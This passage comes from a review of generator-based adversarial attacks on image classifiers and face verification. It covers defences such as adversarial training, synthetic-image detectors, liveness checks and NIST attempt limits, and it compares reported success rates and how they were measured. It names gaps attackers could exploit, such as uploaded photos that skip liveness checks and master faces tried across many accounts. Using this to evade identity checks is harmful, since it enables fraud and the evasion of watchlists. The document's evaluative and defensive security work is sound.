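For DiffPrivate, most of this gain may have little to do with adversarial training, because its images transfer poorly even between undefended models. When Shapira and colleagues computed them on convolutional networks and submitted them to SwinT, a model with a different design, SwinT still matched 90 to 97% of the LFW faces. Switching to an undisclosed model would therefore have worked about as well as StyleAT. BoundStyle's images transfer much better between models, so the gain of up to 33 points against BoundStyle is stronger evidence that adversarial training itself helps.

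StyleAT has been tested only against dodging, and only on digital images. Impersonation is a separate risk, because a model trained to ignore visible changes to a face might also ignore some differences between people. The team set the threshold using ordinary strangers, which doesn't rule this out. StyleAT also comes with no guarantee of robustness. Shapira and colleagues suggest randomised smoothing in latent space, which Pérez and colleagues had used to certify face models against changes in five attributes.

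Better robustness also makes these edits less effective for people who use them to protect their privacy. A model hardened with StyleAT recognises more of the faces that tools such as DiffPrivate are meant to hide.

### Detectors of synthetic images

Another defence is a detector that checks whether a generator made or edited the picture. It could catch a master face without information about whom the face was meant to match, and send suspicious uploads to a person for review. It needs no change to the face recognition model.

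Shapira and colleagues point out that even a perfect detector of generated or edited images wouldn't establish who is in the picture. An honest user may submit a portrait with a beauty filter. A system that rejected every edited picture would turn away many such users, while one that accepted them would still need a robust face model. Object classifiers have a similar problem, since a generated image of a goldfinch should still get the label "goldfinch".

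Detectors of generated images often do poorly on images from generators they weren't trained on. Carlini and Farid (2020) showed in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* that attackers can also fool these detectors. Shapira and colleagues therefore recommend detectors as an additional layer of defence.

### Liveness checks and injected images

Most attacks that use generators against face verification produce an image file, and a login system can make it hard to submit one. Liveness checks, known in standards as presentation attack detection, look for signs that a living person is in front of the camera. They are meant to stop people from holding up a printed face or a screen. NIST requires them for face recognition in its rules for logging in to US government services, and recommends that fewer than 7% of impostor attacks get past them in testing.

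A liveness check at the camera is of little use if the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a file or fake video straight into the system. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) include a volume on enrolling new users, where this is a particular concern because applicants often use their own devices. Its chapter on threats, *Threats and Security Considerations*, lists such injection attacks separately from other kinds of identity fraud. It recommends several measures together:

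- liveness checks of both kinds, active and passive
- verification that the picture comes from a genuine sensor
- a protected connection between the device and the server
- analysis of incoming files for signs of forgery

The first measure makes a prepared still picture harder to use, and the next two make it harder to insert any picture. These measures don't require the face model to be robust, which is an advantage given StyleAT's results. The Kantara Initiative, which certifies services against NIST's guidelines, has added criteria for detecting injected images, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

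These measures need a live camera session. When someone uploads an old photograph to a social network, there is no session to check, so a picture altered for dodging goes straight to the face model.

### Limits on attempts

NIST's login rules also limit failed attempts. A system may allow five in a row, or ten if it has an adequate liveness check. After that, it must wait at least 30 seconds before each new attempt, and it must switch off face recognition for the account after 50 failures, or 100 with the liveness check.

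The cap on attempts rules out a long search on one account, since Latent-HSJA's reported results start at 500 queries, five to ten times the maximum. The delays matter less, since 45 extra attempts at 30 seconds each take less than 25 minutes.

Master faces need fewer attempts, so the match threshold matters more. NIST requires a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better for every demographic group. At that rate, Paik and colleagues' fitted faces matched less than 0.5% of LFW targets. But limiting attempts per account doesn't stop an attacker from trying a few faces on each of many accounts. NIST's requirement that a face be used only together with a physical device, such as the owner's phone, is more effective because a matching face alone isn't enough to get in.

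Limits on submissions do little against attacks computed in advance on another model, because these may need only one. They also don't help against dodging, where the attacker wants the face comparison to fail. Kilany and Mahfouz mention face checks that stop one person from getting several driving licences under different names. One altered photograph can be enough to get past such a check.

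## What the reported success rates measure

Song and colleagues reported success rates of 84 to 92%, Na and colleagues 100%, and Friedlander and colleagues 6 to 64%. These figures can't be used to rank the attacks, because each team counted different things as successes and divided by different totals.

### What each study counted

| Study | Generator | Victim | Access to the victim | What counts as a success | Out of what | Reported rate | Did people check the label? |
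|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | AC-GAN | Defended classifiers of digits and faces | White-box | People still see the intended class | Images that already fool the victim | 84–92% | Yes, five per image |
| *HRFA*, birds | BigGAN | Two ImageNet classifiers | White-box | Wrong label after a filter | 2,000 adversarial images | 92–100% | No |
| *HRFA*, faces | StyleGAN | FaceNet | White-box | No match after a filter | 3,000 portraits | 58–99.6% | No |
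| Dunn and colleagues | BigGAN's inner layers | Four ImageNet classifiers | White-box | Chosen wrong label within a size limit, class intact | Pictures that the victim and the judges both accepted before the attack | Over 80% | Yes, five per image |
| Xiao and colleagues | StyleGAN2 | Three face models | Black-box, using a substitute's gradients | Match with the target person | 400 pairs from CelebA-HQ | 24.5–65.8% | No |
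| Na and colleagues | StyleGAN | Classifier of 307 celebrities | Top label only | The wanted label | 100 photographs whose encoded copies kept their label | 100% | No |
| Friedlander and colleagues | StyleGAN | Six face models | Outputs of the attacker's own copy | People who match at least one of nine faces | 5,749 people in LFW | 6–64% | Not applicable |
| Maryam and colleagues | BigGAN | VGG19 | Confidence scores | Any wrong label | Starting pictures that the victim got right | 88–100% | Yes, but the rate ignores their answers |
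| Shapira and colleagues | StyleGAN3 | Seven face models | White-box | No match with another photograph of the same person | 216 or 156 pairs | 47–68% at the largest budget | Yes, in a separate study |

Song and colleagues' success rate measures how often the picture kept its class, not how hard the target classifier was to fool. The *HRFA* rates include any errors that the filter causes by itself. The design of Na and colleagues' search guarantees its 100% success rate.

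Two of the rates depend on how large a change the attack is allowed to make. Dunn and colleagues plotted the share of pictures that fooled each classifier against the size of the perturbation, and the "over 80%" figure is for the largest perturbations plotted. With Shapira and colleagues' BoundStyle attack, the ResNet failed to match 6.5% of LFW pairs at the smallest budget and 60.5% at the largest. These failure rates are one minus robust accuracy, so they include the roughly 1% of pairs that the model fails to match without any attack.

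Friedlander and colleagues measured how much of a population master faces could match, so the useful comparison is with chance. Because a master face isn't meant to show any particular person, nearly every match is an error, and the true label is rarely in question.

Even within one experiment, the success rate can depend greatly on the choice of denominator. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, used StyleGAN2 to look for handwritten digits that a small classifier mislabels. In one run, they went through 504 random codes to find 25 candidates that passed automatic checks, and people accepted 11 of these as valid. The success rate is 44% of the candidates or 2.2% of the codes.

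### When the picture's true label changes

If a latent search turns a pizza into a pie, a classifier that stops labelling the image "pizza" has made no mistake. A success rate that counts such images as successes can hide large differences between attacks. Maryam and colleagues ran their search on both BigGAN and Stable Diffusion. At the larger step size, both attacks had a 100% success rate, meaning that the classifier stopped giving the label "pizza" for every usable starting picture. But people still saw pizza in 63 of Stable Diffusion's 73 results (86%) and in only 44 of BigGAN's 99 (44%), and only these are confirmed errors. Part of the difference may be due to the team's fine-tuning of Stable Diffusion specifically on pizza.

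The problem remained with the smaller step size. The BigGAN search fooled the classifier when starting from 87 of the 99 pizza images, but only 36 of the results still showed pizza.

Some generated pictures are wrong before the attack begins. Dunn and colleagues' human judges rejected roughly 53 in 192 unaltered BigGAN pictures, although the classifier had given all of them their intended label. Agreement between the generator and the classifier therefore can't replace a human check.

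Dunn and colleagues also considered replacing the judges with a cap on the size of the perturbation. A tight cap lets through fewer pictures whose class has changed, but it also excludes larger changes that would have left the class intact.

Automatic validators have not reliably separated valid images from invalid ones either. Riccio and Tonella tested two that reject an image if an autoencoder, trained on the same data as the classifier, reconstructs it badly. Both accepted every ImageNet picture, including BigGAN pictures in which people saw no real object. On handwritten digits, they rejected about two thirds of the images from one pixel-based method, although people could read them.

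These validators also don't check whether the class has changed. In one search of a generator's latent space, using house-number images, people recognised a digit in 90% of the pictures, but only 9% of those still showed the original 5. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* used human judges because image metrics often don't match what people see.

Checking the labels of a random sample of generated images also makes an attack look more valid than it is, because images whose class has changed are more likely to be among the apparent errors. In *DILLEMA* (2025), a method that alters photographs with a diffusion model, people found the original label intact in 99.7% of 300 randomly chosen results, but in 82.7% of the images that a ResNet18 had misclassified.

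### People and face models on the same kinds of edits

Judging whether two portraits show the same person is harder than judging whether a picture shows a pizza. In Shapira and colleagues' user study, a convenience sample of 181 participants each judged 30 pairs of faces. Ten pairs showed different people. The other 20 showed the same person, with one photograph unaltered and the other either unaltered or edited with BoundStyle or DiffPrivate. The team drew the images at random from LFW and VGG-Face combined.

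The participants matched about 85% of the unaltered same-person pairs. They matched 64.8% at BoundStyle's smallest budget and 33.2% (95% confidence interval 27.5 to 39.3%) at its largest. The seven undefended face models matched about 99% of unaltered pairs.

One reasonable definition of a model error is a pair that a person matches but the model doesn't. The study doesn't report how often this happened, but the two match rates set limits on it. If people match a share $h$ of the pairs and the models match a share $m$, the share of model errors $e$ must satisfy

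$$\max(0,\ h - m) \leq e \leq \min(h,\ 1 - m)$$

The models make an error when they fail to match a pair that people match. There can't be more of these errors than pairs that people match, or than pairs that the models fail to match. If people match more pairs than the models do, there are at least as many errors as the difference between the two counts.

The table applies these limits. The model column averages the seven models over both datasets, weighted by the number of pairs in each.

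| Attack and budget | Matched by people | Matched by models | Model errors, at least | Model errors, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoundStyle, 1 | 64.8% | 88% | 0% | 12% |
| BoundStyle, 1.5 | 57.3% | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| BoundStyle, 2 | 48.2% | 68% | 0% | 32% |
| BoundStyle, 3 | 33.2% | 42% | 0% | 33% |
| DiffPrivate, 2 | 69.8% | 85% | 0% | 15% |
| DiffPrivate, 4 | 54.9% | 56% | 0% | 44% |
| DiffPrivate, 6 | 47.0% | 27% | 20% | 47% |

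The models did better than people at every BoundStyle budget, so these averages alone don't establish that the models made any errors a person would have avoided. At the largest budget, the models failed on 58% of pairs, but at most 33% of all pairs can be such errors. Shapira and colleagues describe the largest budgets as stress tests, not realistic conditions.

When DiffPrivate used its largest budget, people matched more pairs than the models did, so the models must have been wrong on at least 20% of the pairs. This fits the evidence that DiffPrivate adds faint noise, which affects the models more than it affects people.

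The limits assume that the images people saw were typical of those the models failed on. Human failure also doesn't prove that a face has changed identity, since people missed 15% of the unaltered pairs. One way to allow for this is to divide each group's accuracy by its accuracy on unaltered pairs. People kept 76% of their accuracy at BoundStyle's smallest budget and 39% at its largest. The models still did better, keeping 89% and 43%.

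A stricter definition counts every failed match as an error, because the edited picture started as a photograph of the person being matched. This makes sense for an operator who wants to catch people evading a watchlist. But when large edits are allowed, the attack resembles a good disguise, and its success is weaker evidence of flaws peculiar to the model.

### Whether generated images lie on the image manifold

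The argument for latent search is that a generator's outputs approximate the image manifold. *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images* (Rafi, Rosa and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely generated images follow the distribution of real ones by training classifiers to tell the two apart. If both came from the same distribution, no classifier could do better than 50% on new images. The classifiers distinguished StyleGAN faces from real ones with close to 100% accuracy.

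The team then blurred or shrank the images, or reduced them to outlines, and trained new classifiers each time. Accuracy fell to about 50% only when hardly anything of the image was left, as when the team shrank a face from 256 by 256 pixels to 4 by 4. With digits from an AC-GAN, the type of generator that Song and colleagues used, one classifier was still right 80% of the time after heavy blurring. The differences evidently extend beyond fine texture.

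This is strong evidence that the generators don't reproduce the distribution of real images. The test compares whole collections, so it doesn't show that any particular picture is unnatural. A generator that made flawless portraits, but only of people under thirty, would also fail.

Newer generators leave fewer traces for detectors to find. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) measures how often detectors rate a random generated image as more likely to be fake than a random real one. Three detectors averaged 99.2 to 99.8% on 18 generators from 2022 or earlier, the period of BigGAN and StyleGAN, but 79 to 95% on five generators from 2026.

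A victim model's errors could in principle come from the traces a generator usually leaves in its images rather than from the attacker's edit. Buzhinsky and colleagues provide a control for this with five small face classifiers. The classifiers labelled 94.9 to 98.2% of unaltered generated faces correctly, and each did slightly better on these than on real photographs, so the usual traces didn't cause many errors.

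A search can still find unusual codes that produce artifacts that do mislead the attacked model. Probable codes can produce artifacts too. Buzhinsky and colleagues found visible artifacts in many altered faces, even though the altered codes were more probable under the generator's training distribution than the original ones.

Keeping codes near the average does seem to help. Merabishvili and colleagues used StyleGAN's version of the truncation trick, which pulls each style vector $w$ towards the average $\bar{w}$:

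$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi(w - \bar{w})$$

Reducing $\psi$ from 1 to 0.6 raised the share of candidates that people accepted from 44% to 80% for handwritten digits and from 52% to 68% for CIFAR-10. For clothing, the share was already 92% at $\psi = 1$. The reduction also made the pictures less varied. These estimates are rough because each setting had only 25 candidates. The 95% confidence interval for the 44% figure runs from about 24% to 65%.

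Training gives little assurance that a code in $\mathcal{W}^+$ will produce a natural face. Such a code can give each of the 18 layers a different style vector, but ordinary sampling gives them all the same one. Xiao and colleagues searched this larger space, as did Na and colleagues. Attackers could compare their final codes' distances from the average face with those Abdal and colleagues measured for portraits and cats.

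Artifacts and changed labels tend to inflate success rates, but missing variation in a generator's output hides real errors. Dunn and colleagues warn that GANs "drop modes", meaning that they fail to learn some kinds of variation in their training data. A search can't find errors on pictures that the generator can't make, so a failed search is weak evidence that the victim is robust.

### Robustness measured in latent space

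Instead of counting errors within one size limit, Buzhinsky and colleagues measured how far a code has to move before the classifier makes an error. They began with a way of adding random noise $u$ to a code $z$ without making it atypical:

$$z' = \frac{z + \epsilon u}{\sqrt{1 + \epsilon^2}}$$

If the entries of $z$ and $u$ are independent and have variance 1, the entries of $z'$ do too. An attacker replaces the random noise with the most harmful change $\Delta$, starting from the shortened code. The "latent adversarial severity" is the average size of the smallest change that causes an error:

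$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left\{\frac{\|\Delta\|_2}{\sqrt{m}} : f\left(G\left(\frac{z}{\sqrt{1 + \epsilon^2}} + \Delta\right)\right) \neq y\right\}\right]$$

Here $m$ is the number of entries in the code, so a severity of 0.1 means that the average smallest change is a tenth of the typical code length. Despite the name, a higher severity means a more robust classifier. A companion measure, latent adversarial accuracy, is the share of images for which the search finds no error within a fixed distance.

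For faces and scenes, these measures rose with the classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs. They did not rise with its resistance to pixel changes, and in some comparisons they fell as that resistance increased. For example, training on noisy images made a classifier of bedrooms and churches more than five times as hard to fool by changing pixels. But with this classifier, 5.2% of generated scenes withstood changes to their codes of up to a tenth of the typical code length, compared with 24.3% with the ordinary one. The two kinds of robustness increased together only on handwritten digits.

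One likely reason is that noise training lowered accuracy on faces and scenes. This would agree with Stutz, Hein and Schiele's view that errors on the manifold are ordinary generalisation errors. The evidence is limited, however, because each dataset had only five small classifiers and the generated scenes had visible flaws.

The starting picture also affected the results. For the ordinary face classifier, the smallest change averaged 6.9% of the typical code length for generated faces and 9.7% for reconstructions of real photographs. Buzhinsky and colleagues suggest that the generated faces were of lower quality and that this made the classifier less confident from the start. An attack can therefore have a higher success rate on generated pictures than on photographs.

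### What a sound report should state

Authors could avoid much of this confusion by giving the number of images at each stage as well as a final percentage. For an object classifier, the most informative rate is

$$E = \frac{\text{images right before the attack, wrong after it, and with their class intact}}{\text{images that the victim got right and people accepted before the attack}}$$

Dunn and colleagues' protocol comes closest to this. To interpret such a rate, readers also need:

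- the generator, the latent space searched, and how far the final codes lie from those that normal sampling produces
- the number of starting images, and how many the authors discarded because of wrong labels, failed inversions or automatic checks
- the victim's error rate on unaltered generated or reconstructed images, with any filter in place
- the attacker's access and number of queries and, for face verification, the false accept rate at the threshold
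- the success rate at several sizes of change, with confidence intervals
- human judgements of the images that the victim got wrong, and of the same images before the attack

Judges need a way to express doubt. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of generated ImageNet pictures, lets them answer "class", "partly class" or "not class", and shows them a real photograph of each class first. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) reports how often judges were unsure and how well they agreed. For faces, people and models should judge the same pairs, so that authors can count the failed matches that a person would have avoided instead of estimating them from averages.
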